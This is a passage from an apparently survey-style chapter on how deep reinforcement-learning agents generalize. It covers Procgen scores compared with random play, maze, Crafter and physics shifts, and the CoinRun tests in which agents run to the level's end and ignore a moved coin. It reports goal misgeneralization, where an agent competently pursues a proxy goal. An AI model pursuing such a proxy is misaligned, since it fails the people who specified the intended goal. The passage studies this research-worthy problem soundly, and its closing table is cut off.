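Here J_M(π) is the return if M is the true description, and P(M | D) is the probability of M after training. The agent has to act without knowing which M is true. Ghosh and colleagues call this an "epistemic POMDP". A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden.

A good player in such a problem tries something else when a first attempt fails, but ordinary training does not teach this. Ghosh and colleagues showed this by turning image recognition into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label from ten options. It loses a point for each wrong guess, and the game ends when it guesses correctly or has used 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with deep Q-learning, a method that learns to predict how much reward each action will bring.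 On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong guess until the game ended.

Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. An agent that repeats its wrong guess loses 20 points on each of the other pictures, or 2 points per picture on average. An agent that rules out each wrong label can make at most nine mistakes on a picture, so it loses no more than 0.9 points on average. The two agents recognize clothes equally well and score the same in training, where the first guess is nearly always right, so training does not favor the agent that can recover.

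A maze agent with the same habit might walk straight to a dead end and stay there. An observer could easily mistake this for skilled pursuit of a wrong goal, when the agent is only repeating a wrong guess about where the cheese is.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still do worse on average than acting at random. In their example, the agent chooses between "stay", which earns nothing, and "switch", which earns 1 in the likely world and loses c in the unlikely one. If the unlikely world has a probability of 1% and c is 150, always switching earns an average of 0.99 − 1.50 = −0.51 per step. Choosing between the two actions at random, with equal probability, loses half as much.

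Something similar happened in Procgen when Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 levels of Maze. Its score on new mazes fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the levels and penalizes differences between them. It then combines the policies so that an action stays likely if at least one of them gives it a high probability. LEEP avoided the decline, and in the usual test with 200 levels it also beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish.

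### Scores compared with chance

If training can leave an agent worse than random, a score on unseen levels is hard to interpret without knowing what random play would earn there. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) measured this baseline for eight Procgen games on the easy setting. Keshari trained six PPO agents per game on 200 levels for 8 million steps, three with the standard IMPALA network and three with a variant that combines image features at several scales. Each agent then played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on 100 held-out levels. A program that pressed buttons at random played the same sets of levels.

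The test also compared two ways of choosing actions from a trained policy, which assigns each action a probability. Sampling draws an action at random according to those probabilities, while greedy selection always takes the most probable action. The table gives average raw scores.

| Game | Training levels, sampled | Unseen levels, sampled | Unseen levels, greedy | Unseen levels, random play | Sampled play against random play on unseen levels |
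|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 | Better |
| FruitBot | 24.10 | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 | Better |
| Miner | 7.48 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 | Better |
| CoinRun | 5.74 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 | Better |
| Dodgeball | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.47 | Better |
| BigFish | 4.40 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 0.84 | Inconclusive |
| BossFight | 1.70 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.09 | Inconclusive |
| Heist | 4.42 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 | No difference found |

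In Miner, agents that sampled their actions scored five times as much as random play on unseen levels, but the same networks scored below random play in all six runs when actions were selected greedily. In FruitBot, greedy selection did better than sampling, so no single correction converts sampled scores into greedy ones.

Keshari suggests that an agent with only a slight preference for an action can get stuck if it always follows that preference, whereas random movement would eventually free it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an agent repeats the same wrong guess. Keshari also tested another explanation, which is that several of the 15 buttons do the same thing in some games. The probability of a policy's most likely move may then be split between buttons, so that a less likely move is chosen instead. Adding up the probabilities of duplicate buttons before choosing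 changed the type of move on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist. Neither score rose above random play, which makes this second explanation less likely but does not prove the first.

Duplicate buttons also distort entropy, a common measure of whether training has finished. Entropy is higher when a policy spreads its probability more evenly over the actions, and with 15 actions it can be at most ln 15, or about 2.71. Duplicate buttons can keep entropy high late in training, which can be mistaken for a failure to learn which actions to prefer. Entropy exceeded Keshari's chosen cut-off of 2.0 in six of the eight games, but in four of those six the agents were clearly better than random on unseen levels. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from indifference between buttons with identical effects. In FruitBot, entropy fell from 2.08 to 0.70 once Keshari merged such buttons.

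Comparison with random play matters most in Heist. The game gives a reward of 10 for taking the gem and nothing otherwise, so the agents' average scores imply that they took it in about 29% of unseen levels, against 32% for random play. Keshari trained more agents for 25 million steps. Their success rate rose to 69% on the 200 training levels but showed no measurable improvement on unseen levels, where it was 30%. These longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training time was not the only difference.

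These results change how one should read several older kinds of finding:

- A small gap is weak evidence of generalization. In CoinRun the gap was only 0.02 points, but the agents missed the coin in 43% of levels, both familiar and new.
- A difference between two gaps can also mislead. After 25 million steps in Heist, the variant network had a significantly smaller gap than the standard one, although neither was clearly better than random play on unseen levels.
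- High entropy does not show that an agent has failed to learn, particularly in games with many duplicate buttons.
- A low score under greedy selection may reflect the action rule, and the same network may play well with sampling.

Keshari read the code behind twelve Procgen projects and does not say that any published number is wrong. Eleven of the projects tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions from their PPO-style agents, nine without any explicit choice in the code at that point. Six reported a running average over recent episodes, which mixes several versions of the agent, but all six measured training and test scores in the same way, so their comparisons are at least consistent. The main result of the 2018 study also holds, since solving 98% of unseen CoinRun levels is far beyond chance.

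Keshari's agents were weak, with an average normalized return of 0.19 on unseen levels after 8 million steps. In CoinRun and BossFight they were clearly behind the original Procgen agents at the same stage. The exact scores therefore reflect short training runs. The Heist result probably holds more widely, because Keshari reads the original paper's curve for unseen Heist levels as ending near 2, which is no better than random play.

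### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have improved on PPO, but scores on the easy setting are still far from the top of the scale. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, trained agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps with a more stable form of deep Q-learning. These agents had an average normalized return of 0.40 on unseen levels, compared with 0.33 for the original PPO agents. The gap was larger when averaging only the middle half of the scores, at 0.39 compared with 0.27.

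A normalized return of 0.40 means different things in different games. In CoinRun it is a raw score of 5 + 0.40 × 5 = 7, or 70% of levels solved, and in Heist it would be 61% of levels. In BigFish it is 16.6 points out of a possible 40, which an agent could earn in many ways. Chen and colleagues' gains were largest in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, which give rewards often, while Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult.

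In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) kept PPO but changed the network. The usual IMPALA network passes every value in its final feature maps to the next layer, which preserves where on the screen each feature appeared. Impoola-CNN passes on only the average of each map. The idea came from a programming mistake that had cut the next layer to a tiny fraction of its size without hurting the agent's performance much. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters.

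On the easy setting, the ordinary network was only slightly behind the Impoola network on its training levels but further behind on new ones, so it had learned the games but transferred less of what it learned. To find out why, Trumpp and colleagues took images from BigFish and shifted all the fish by the same few pixels. The ordinary agent's action probabilities changed considerably, and the Impoola agent's changed much less. Some failures on unseen levels may therefore come from depending on exact screen positions, which is a problem with perception, not goals.

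Scores from different papers are hard to compare. For the hard setting, Trumpp and colleagues used 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, while the original test used 500 levels and 200 million steps. They also describe a normalized return of zero as equivalent to random play, but zero is the score of the blind agent, which cannot see the level and usually scores higher than random play. Keshari found that random play in CoinRun scores −0.34 on this scale.

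All these agents are small networks trained from scratch on a few hundred levels. Their scores show how well such networks perform after that much experience and don't indicate the limits of current AI.

All the agents so far trained online, meaning they played the game themselves and saw the results of their actions. In offline training, an agent learns only from recordings of earlier play. It can't try an action to see what happens, and it knows only the levels in the recordings. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) note in *Imagined Autocurricula* that existing offline methods often fail on new levels for this reason.

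They tried to give an offline agent some of the advantages of practice. From recordings of expert, middling and random play, they trained a world model, a network that predicts the next image from the last four images and the actions taken. A second network predicts rewards and the end of the episode. The agent then practises inside these predictions, starting from a recorded scene. Half the time it returns to scenes where play had gone better than it predicted, since it probably still has something to learn from them. The adversary in minimax-regret training similarly steers practice towards levels where the agent has most to gain.

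In seven Procgen games, Güzel and colleagues found that agents trained in a world model did significantly better on unseen levels than the best earlier methods they compared. Some competence can therefore carry over to new levels even when the agent has never played the real game. An online agent still has a clear advantage because it can correct its mistakes by playing the real game, whereas a world model may contain the same mistakes.

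### What an average return leaves out

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts on 100 unseen levels. Agent A has a 60% chance of success on every level, while Agent B always solves 60 of the levels and never solves the other 40. Their average returns are identical, so the average doesn't distinguish an agent that is unreliable on every level from one that is reliable on only some.

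A second attempt at each level can tell A and B apart. If p_i is the chance of solving level i, the average return estimates only the mean of p_i, while the share of levels that an agent solves on both attempts estimates the mean of p_i². That share is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, for A and 60% for B. The test works only if the agent samples its actions, because a greedy agent in a game without randomness repeats the same actions and, like B, solves each level either both times or not at all.

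Some researchers count solved levels instead of adding up rewards. *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs* (2021) splits CoinRun into 400 training levels and 600 test levels and records whether the agent solves each test level. The result is easy to understand, but in CoinRun it gives the same information as average reward, because every solved level gives the same reward. Counting would be more informative in games with partial rewards, such as Miner, because an agent that collects half of the diamonds in every level can have the same average reward as one that clears half of the levels.

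An average return can't distinguish a capability failure from a wrong goal either, since both can earn nothing. Keshari's Heist agents scored about the same as random play, but they may have behaved differently. A capability failure is the more likely explanation, since the agents did well on levels they had practised. To confirm it, someone would have to record which keys the agents picked up, which locks they opened and where they ended up.

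The failure rate on unseen levels limits how often an agent can have failed by competently pursuing the wrong goal. The IMPALA agents of 2018 failed in 2.2% of unseen CoinRun levels after training on 16,000 levels, and in 33% after training on 100. These were almost certainly capability failures, since an agent that skilfully headed for the end of the level would have collected the coin.

Some successes should also be discounted, because an agent can solve a level by luck. Keshari's CoinRun agents solved 57% of unseen levels, but a blind agent solves about half. If Keshari's agents had the skill to solve a share s of levels and did only as well as a blind agent on the rest, then s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.57, so s is about 14%.

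## Levels that are harder or look different from training

An agent that trains on enough generated levels usually does about as well on new ones from the same generator. It may still fail on levels that the generator never or very rarely produces, such as a maze three times as wide or a world with trees of a different colour.

### Inside and outside the training range

Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call whatever determines a level its "context". In Procgen, the context is a single random number. In other environments, it is a list of settings that researchers can adjust one at a time, such as the number of enemies or the strength of gravity. A new context can change the starting state (including the layout and size of the level), how things look to the agent, the dynamics (what happens when the agent acts) or the reward.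 Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state and 29 the appearance, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. Building a simulator with adjustable physics takes more work than rearranging or repainting objects.

The survey illustrates the main types of test with a simulator that has two settings, friction and gravity. In each training level, either friction or gravity lies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1.

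- Friction 0.5 with gravity 1 tests interpolation.
- Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 tests combinatorial interpolation, because each value is familiar but the combination never occurred.
- Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 tests extrapolation.

Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along a numerical scale to be the easiest kind of generalisation and extrapolation to a new category, such as an unfamiliar colour scheme, to be the hardest. They think standard reinforcement learning is unlikely to succeed when a test requires extrapolation, because there is no reason to expect a policy to act correctly on values it never encountered in training. Researchers can't easily run such tests in Procgen, where they can generate a level from a new random seed but can't choose a lower friction.

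### Hand-designed mazes

Several research groups have run nearly the same maze test, so it is possible to look for progress. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) trained agents in mazes of 15 by 15 squares with randomly placed walls, then tested them mostly in mazes designed by people. The agent sees only the five-by-five patch in front of it, has a memory, and earns a reward for reaching the goal. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used training mazes of the same size, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) used mazes of 13 by 13 squares.

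The table gives the average share of attempts in which agents reached the goal in the test mazes. Domain randomization generates every training maze at random. The best method in each experiment instead favoured mazes the agent could still learn from.

| Experiment | Training mazes | Test mazes | Training runs per method | Domain randomization | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, first | 15 × 15, up to 25 walls | 8 | 10 | 40% | 60% |
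| Jiang, second | 15 × 15, up to 60 walls | 12 | 5 | 62% | 90% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 15 × 15, about 74 walls | 12 | 10 | 60% | 83% |
| Mead and colleagues | 13 × 13 | 8 | 8 | 76% | 96% |

A random generator can put a wall in any square, so the agent has seen every piece of a hand-designed maze but not the arrangement. The test resembles combinatorial interpolation, but it also requires extrapolation if the maze has more walls than any training maze. In Jiang's first experiment, raising the training limit from 25 walls to 50 let agents trained with domain randomization solve nearly all the test mazes, although this took about twice as much training.

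These studies' tables don't give matching solve rates for the training mazes, so the exact drop is unknown. If agents trained with domain randomization solved every training maze, they lost between 24 and 60 percentage points on the test mazes. In the 2018 CoinRun study, the better network lost 33 points on new levels after training on 100 levels, but less than 2 after training on 4,000. The maze agents kept training on new mazes, so they would probably have lost little on unseen mazes of the same kind. Most of their loss probably came from the different design of the test mazes.

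One of Jiang's smaller experiments tested the same agents inside and outside the training range. The agents had to cross a seven-by-seven grid without touching lava, and trained on grids with 0 to 20 lava tiles. After a short training run, agents trained with domain randomization solved 89% of empty grids, 33% of grids with ten lava tiles and 5% of grids from a different generator. The solve rate fell by 56 points between the first two tests, which were inside the training range, and by another 28 points on the grids from the different generator. The size of a drop therefore depends on which familiar levels the researchers use for comparison.

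Progress since 2023 is hard to see in the maze results. Jiang's older study used nearly the same twelve test mazes as Yuan and colleagues' study, and its best score is higher. ACCEL, a method that makes small changes to mazes the agent still finds challenging, averaged 90% in Jiang's experiment but 65% when Yuan and colleagues ran it. Differences in implementation can matter as much as differences between methods. Yuan and colleagues also used the twelve test mazes to choose settings such as how often to repeat old levels, so their 83% score may be somewhat optimistic. Mead and colleagues report the highest scores, but on fewer mazes. Their settings work out to about 3.9 billion training steps for domain randomization, 16 times as many as Yuan and colleagues used, which may explain why even this simple method did well.

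The averages also hide large differences between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In one maze, the ten domain-randomization agents trained by Yuan and colleagues had an average solve rate of 40%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. If four agents always solved the maze and six never did, the standard deviation would be about 49 points, so the real agents must have come close to either always or never solving it.

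### Much larger mazes

Jiang also tested the agents from the second experiment in generated mazes of increasing size, without further training. The table compares domain randomization with ACCEL and PLR, a method that returns to challenging mazes without changing them. Jiang trained two versions of ACCEL, so some cells give a range.

| Test maze | Domain randomization | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
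| Medium | 45% | 62% | 88–93% |
| 51 × 51 | Failed | 25% | 53% |
| 101 × 101 | 4% | 4% | 7–8% |

The solve rate fell steeply as mazes got larger, but agents still solved 53% of 51 × 51 mazes, which have more than eleven times the area of the training mazes. That is much better than Kirk and colleagues' warning about extrapolation would suggest. Yuan and colleagues have since raised the solve rate at this size to 72%, even though they allowed only 3,000 steps per attempt and Jiang allowed 5,000.

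The same agents solved only 36% of the medium mazes. The time limit of 250 steps is a more likely explanation than difficulty, since smaller mazes are unlikely to require more skill. An agent that explores slowly but steadily can run out of time, and the solve rate counts that attempt as a failure even if the agent behaved sensibly.

### Skills that random levels rarely require

Mead and colleagues made the mazes harder by adding a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore the key and treat the door as another piece of wall, so it gets little practice at unlocking. In the eight test mazes, the door always blocked the way to the goal. Agents trained with domain randomization succeeded in 52% of attempts, down from 76% in the ordinary mazes, while those trained with the best method succeeded in 93%.

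A version of PLR did worse on the key-and-door tests after training in larger mazes, scoring 84% after 13 × 13 mazes, 77% after 17 × 17 and 43% after 21 × 21. The agents in larger mazes received half as many updates, which accounts for some of the decline. Mead and colleagues point out that random generation also becomes less likely to produce a level that requires the key as mazes grow. An agent may therefore fail on levels well within the sizes it trained on, because its training rarely required the skill those levels test.

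The results were worse in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Mead and colleagues trained agents on random 9 × 9 puzzles and tested them on 20 hand-designed ones of up to 13 × 13 squares, with eight runs per method. Agents trained with domain randomization solved none of the 20 in any run, while those trained with ACCEL succeeded in about half of their attempts on average. However, most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, since a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. The agents trained with domain randomization may therefore have learned very little in training, in which case their score of zero doesn't measure a loss of competence.

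Performance can also vary greatly between tasks in the same layout. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), agents trained with domain randomization succeeded in 66% of attempts at a hand-designed problem about arranging keys. In the same corridors, they succeeded in 2% of attempts at a problem that required finding something.

### Changed appearance

A change of appearance can leave the layout and the necessary movements exactly as they were. Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, studied such changes in Crafter, a game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights enemies in a new 64 × 64 world each episode. There are 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond, and the overall score is

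S = exp( (1/22) Σ_i ln(1 + s_i) )

where s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives rare achievements a lot of weight. Raising one from 0% to 1% of episodes improves the score as much as raising another from 49% to 99%.

Stanić and colleagues drew four versions of the objects that agents meet most often, including trees, cows, stones and zombies. In the mildest test, agents trained with all four versions in equal numbers and then met only three of them. In the most extreme test, agents trained with one version and then met only the other three. Further tests doubled or halved the number of objects, sometimes repeatedly, which made enemies more common or food scarcer. The tests used 15 new environments in all. The researchers trained ten agents of each type for a million steps.

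When only the world map changed, a standard PPO agent scored 10.4 in training and 10.3 in the test. When other parts of the environment changed, standard agents failed to generalize. Agents whose networks divide the image into patches or objects did better, perhaps because they could still use what they had learned about objects that looked the same.

Craftax, a more complex successor to Crafter, allows much longer training. Yuan and colleagues trained agents in it for about a billion steps and tested them in 20 worlds, where domain randomization averaged 27.7 points and their own method averaged 31.2. The test is closer to an ordinary held-out test than to the out-of-distribution test they call it, because they generated the 20 worlds at random and also used them to choose settings. The scores therefore don't show that agents now cope better with unfamiliar objects.

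Visual distractions cause similar problems in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks in which the agent can work from camera images. The distractions don't affect the movements required, so a policy should ignore them. Kirk and colleagues report that methods available in 2021 could not solve the hardest combinations of distractions. Randomly altering the training images can help, especially when researchers know what kind of visual change to expect.

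### Changed physics

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) changed the physics of six control tasks but kept the goal and reward the same. In one task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns a point for every time step until the pole tilts too far. The agents received no images, so failures could not come from misreading them.

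Each task had a default version with fixed settings, a random version with settings drawn from a range around the defaults, and an extreme version with every setting drawn from an interval just above or just below that range. An agent trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one therefore had to extrapolate on all the settings at once.

Extrapolation was harder than interpolation. Ordinary algorithms, including PPO, interpolated fairly well after training on varied settings and generally did better than two methods designed for changing environments. One concentrates on the episodes with the lowest reward, and the other gives the agent a memory so it can work out the current physics as it plays.

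Some newer work tries to extend the range of settings an agent can handle without collecting more experience. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes a method that estimates how a small change in a setting would affect the physics and the reward, then uses these estimates to create artificial experience for nearby settings. Because the estimates assume that small changes have proportional effects, they should become less reliable further from the training values.

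### What the failing agents did

A solve rate doesn't distinguish an agent that circles one block from one that explores sensibly until time runs out. Yuan et al. and Mead et al. report solve rates for each maze but don't classify the failures by type. Jiang mainly describes the agents that succeeded. In the 51 × 51 and 101 × 101 mazes, these agents roughly followed the walls, a strategy that works when all the walls are connected.

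Wall-following makes competent failures harder to count, because Orseau and colleagues' method tends to classify a wall-follower as a device rather than an agent. So if a wall-follower got through a huge maze but ended up in the wrong place, the test in Definition 2.1 might record a capability failure.

Jiang also tracked how far a compression algorithm could shorten each agent's sequence of actions during training, which could help with sorting failures. The sequences generally became more compressible as agents grew more decisive, but less compressible when one level generator began to produce impossible mazes and its agent started to act more randomly. Researchers could use this measure to tell random wandering from orderly behaviour, but an agent stuck in a loop also produces a very compressible sequence, so they would still need to record where the agent went.

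In Crafter, an agent that no longer recognized repainted trees might still find water, which looked the same as before. That would be a partial loss of competence, since the agent could still do some of what it had learned.

Jiang describes a partial failure in a two-legged walking robot. Agents trained with domain randomization averaged 262 points on easy ground, out of a maximum of roughly 300, but only 24 on a course with several kinds of obstacle. Agents lost 100 points for falling, and Jiang suggests that many learned to avoid falling instead of trying to move forward. This is a doubtful example of goal misgeneralization, even though such a robot would fail at its task while staying upright well, because avoiding falls was part of the reward and the habit probably formed during training on difficult ground.

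### Skill left over for a wrong goal

None of these maze tests contained a tempting wrong goal, but the solve rates roughly indicate how often an agent could have reached one. If an agent trained with ACCEL preferred another object that was as hard to find as the goal, it would reach that object in about 90% of medium mazes, 53% of 51 × 51 mazes and 8% of 101 × 101 mazes. In the largest mazes, nearly all its failures would be due to a lack of capability, whichever object it was trying to reach.

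The estimate depends on the wrong goal being as hard to achieve as the right one. The wrong goal may be much easier, as in the walking robot example, since a robot can stay upright on ground it can't cross. A large shift could then remove the skill needed for the intended goal but leave enough for a simpler one.

The kind of shift probably matters as well. A change in physics affects how the agent moves, so it interferes with almost any goal the agent might have. New colours may leave its movement intact and only stop it from recognizing its target. If it had also learned to seek something else, it could still travel there competently.

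## CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, then moved the coin away from the right-hand end to test whether the agents had learned to go to the coin or to run right. Their test became the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization, and several teams have since repeated it with other agents and scoring methods.

### The experiment

The agents trained with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun, on the hard setting. They used an IMPALA network that had no memory and saw one image at a time. Each training run took about 30 hours on one GPU.

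After that much varied practice, the agents should rarely fail on new levels through lack of skill. Cobbe and colleagues also designed CoinRun so that existing algorithms, given enough levels and time, could learn a nearly optimal policy for all of its levels.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agents could reach, and gave them no further training. The agents generally ignored the coin, got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. Now and then one bumped into the coin on its way, which ended the episode with full reward. The behaviour was the same across ten random seeds. The team also tested an agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it ran past the coin too.

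Nothing in the training levels could have shown the agent that the coin mattered and the right-hand end didn't. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the study, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick the coin. But they argue that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and that more realistic tasks will probably also have cues that accompany the reward in training but not later. They guess that the agent learned to go right because that policy is simple, since it only has to keep moving in one direction.

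### Two rates from different levels

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. They recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end without getting the coin. Their main chart plots both rates for a series of agents, some of which had encountered a few randomly placed coins in training.

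The two rates come from different levels, although the chart makes them look directly comparable. The team measured capability failures in the training environments, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization in the test environments, where the coin is placed randomly. The 2021 version doesn't mention this difference. It describes running the agents in levels with randomly placed coins, then gives both rates as if they came from the same episodes.

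Suppose an agent dies or gets stuck in 30 of 1,000 ordinary levels, and reaches the end without the coin in 400 of 1,000 levels where the coin has been moved. The other 600 moved-coin episodes are an unknown mix of those where the agent collected the coin and those where it died or got stuck. Reporting 400 competent failures against 30 incompetent ones would therefore compare failures from two different sets of levels, and leave out any incompetent failures in the moved-coin levels.

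The true number of deaths in the moved-coin levels could be lower than 30, because an agent that bumps into a coin halfway never faces the remaining obstacles. It could also be higher, if a coin in an unfamiliar spot disturbs the agent's play. A plausible reason to measure skill in the ordinary levels anyway is that the coin is at the end, so every episode tests the whole course.

For CoinRun the error is probably small because the obstacles are the same in both sets of levels, but it still affects what the study can claim. Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can be a significant issue "even when capability generalization failures are rare", but their chart supports this only for capability failures in levels of the familiar kind. It doesn't show how often the agents stayed competent after the coin moved.

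### An invisible coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into some coins on its way. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would capture a coin it couldn't see, which gives the expected miss rate for a policy that ignores coins.

The agent trained with the coin always at the end had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than that baseline, though the two should have matched. The coin may have influenced its behavior slightly, enough to change a few jumps.

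The two rates may also count slightly different things. An episode counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. The baseline may include every invisible coin the agent failed to capture, even in levels where the agent died on the way. If so, the baseline would be higher even for an agent that was completely indifferent to coins.

Shah and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of this comparison. They trained ten agents with V-MPO, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, on levels drawn from a set of about 100 million, and gave the network a memory. Each agent then played 1,000 episodes, and they compared its average reward when the coin was visible and when it was invisible. Deaths lower both averages in the same way, so they can't distort the difference.

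The two scores were nearly identical. Shah and colleagues conclude that the agent picked up coins by accident on its way to the end of the level. Their agents differed from the original ones in algorithm, memory and number of training levels, so the original agents may still have been attracted to the coin, but only weakly, since they also generally ran past it.

Average reward doesn't distinguish deaths from competent arrivals at the wrong place. Shah and colleagues report that their agent typically reached the end while ignoring the coin, and they published videos of it doing so. They label the videos "cherry-picked", so the clips illustrate the behaviour but don't show how often it happens.

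### Going right, or going to the wall

"Reach the end of the level" is only one possible description of what the agent learned. The end always has a tall wall facing left and is always to the right of where the agent starts, so the agent might have learned to approach walls of that kind or to keep moving right.

Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall would have no reason to go past it, while an agent that had learned to move right would keep going. The agent walked straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. If those cases are independent, a true stopping rate above about 2.6% is unlikely, since at that rate the chance of seeing no stops would be (1 − 0.026)^114, or roughly 5%.

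The result favours "move right", as Langosco and colleagues argue, though perhaps less decisively than the perfect score suggests. In training, the coin stood next to the wall and ended the episode, so the agent never had to act after arriving there. A policy that had used the wall as its target might therefore also have kept moving right after reaching it. The count also starts only when the agent reaches the wall, so it doesn't show how often the agent got that far.

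The critic, which predicts future reward, had instead learned to associate reward with the wall. In one recorded episode with a moved coin, the predicted reward rose far more as the wall came into view than near the coin. In maps of which pixels most affected the prediction, the end wall stood out in both ordinary and moved-coin levels, while the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws did so only occasionally. The maps don't reliably show whether a pixel raises or lowers the prediction, so they are evidence of what the critic responds to, but not of what it rates highly.

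So the network contained two different proxies. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic gave a high value to being near the wall. Training could leave both in place because the wall was always on the right, so moving right always brought the agent closer to it. Only the actor chooses moves after training, so a count of failures based on behaviour measures the actor's proxy and would miss the critic's.

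The permeable wall also makes the agent look less purposeful than it does in the videos. "Go right, and jump if something is in the way" is close to a fixed reaction, which the formal definition of goal misgeneralization distinguishes from goal-seeking. Langosco and colleagues didn't apply their formal test to CoinRun, and they accept that other goals might also explain the behaviour. Few people would doubt that the agent is skilful, but it is less clear whether it has a goal in any stronger sense.

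### Where the agent becomes unsure

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second one, the "expert", on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 moved-coin levels and could hand control to the expert for one step at a time.

The agent handed control to an expert according to a simple rule. In one version, the expert took over when the probability of the agent's most probable action fell below a cut-off, which the researchers had set from the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels. Even rare help of this kind raised the agent's score.

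The agent made most of its requests for help at the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the real novelty. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that it had never been in that situation, because in training the episode had ended by then. Either way, the agent's policy stayed confident through the changed level and became uncertain only once it could go no further right.

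To find out why the agent didn't notice the coin, the team trained two helper policies directly on the moved-coin levels to learn when the expert should take over. One took the screen as input, and the other took only the agent's internal features, the numbers in the next-to-last layer of its network.

| Helper's input | Handed over when the coin was present | Handed over when the coin was absent |
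|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

Both helpers did much better than the simple rules. The one that saw the screen used the coin to decide when to call the expert. The other tended to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins in its training levels happened to be. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

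That may be too strong. A helper's failure to use some information doesn't prove that the information is missing, although this helper would have benefited from finding it. Langosco and colleagues' pixel maps also suggest that the coin sometimes affected their agent's critic, which shares most of its network with the actor. But that was a different trained agent, and the two agents may have learned different features.

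If the inference is right, the label is harder to apply, because Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent could do the intended task with little extra tuning. An agent with no representation of a coin would first have to learn to recognize one. It might then be fairer to say that the agent kept its skill at moving but never learned to see the coin, or lost that ability because nothing in training required it. The episode still counts as a competent failure when failures are classified by behaviour.

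### A recount on 50,000 levels

The largest published count comes from *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), which used the same training recipe of 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. The resulting agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins, even though it supposedly ignores coins.

For comparison, a hand-written policy took no input from the screen and switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, slightly more often than Procgen's blind agent does in ordinary levels.

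With 50,000 levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is about twelve times its standard error, so the choice of levels can't explain it. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent scored higher only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. They give one figure for the agent, so it is unknown how much the difference would vary between training runs.

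The difference is a poor measure of how strongly the coin attracts the agent, because the simple policy dies far more easily. If the simple policy got as far as the coin in 75% of levels, it would have to touch 74% of those coins to score about 55.5% (0.75 × 0.74 ≈ 0.555). If the trained agent got that far in 98% of levels, it would have to touch only about 60% of them to score 59.13%. With these invented survival rates, the trained agent would skip coins more often than a policy that can't see them, perhaps because it jumps more carefully.

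The original study's baseline does not have this problem, because the skill stays the same and only the coin disappears. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues reported. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines and called the new scoring method reasonable.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Compared with | Result |
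|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Missing the coin and reaching the end | An agent that can't see the coin | Fewer misses than the baseline |
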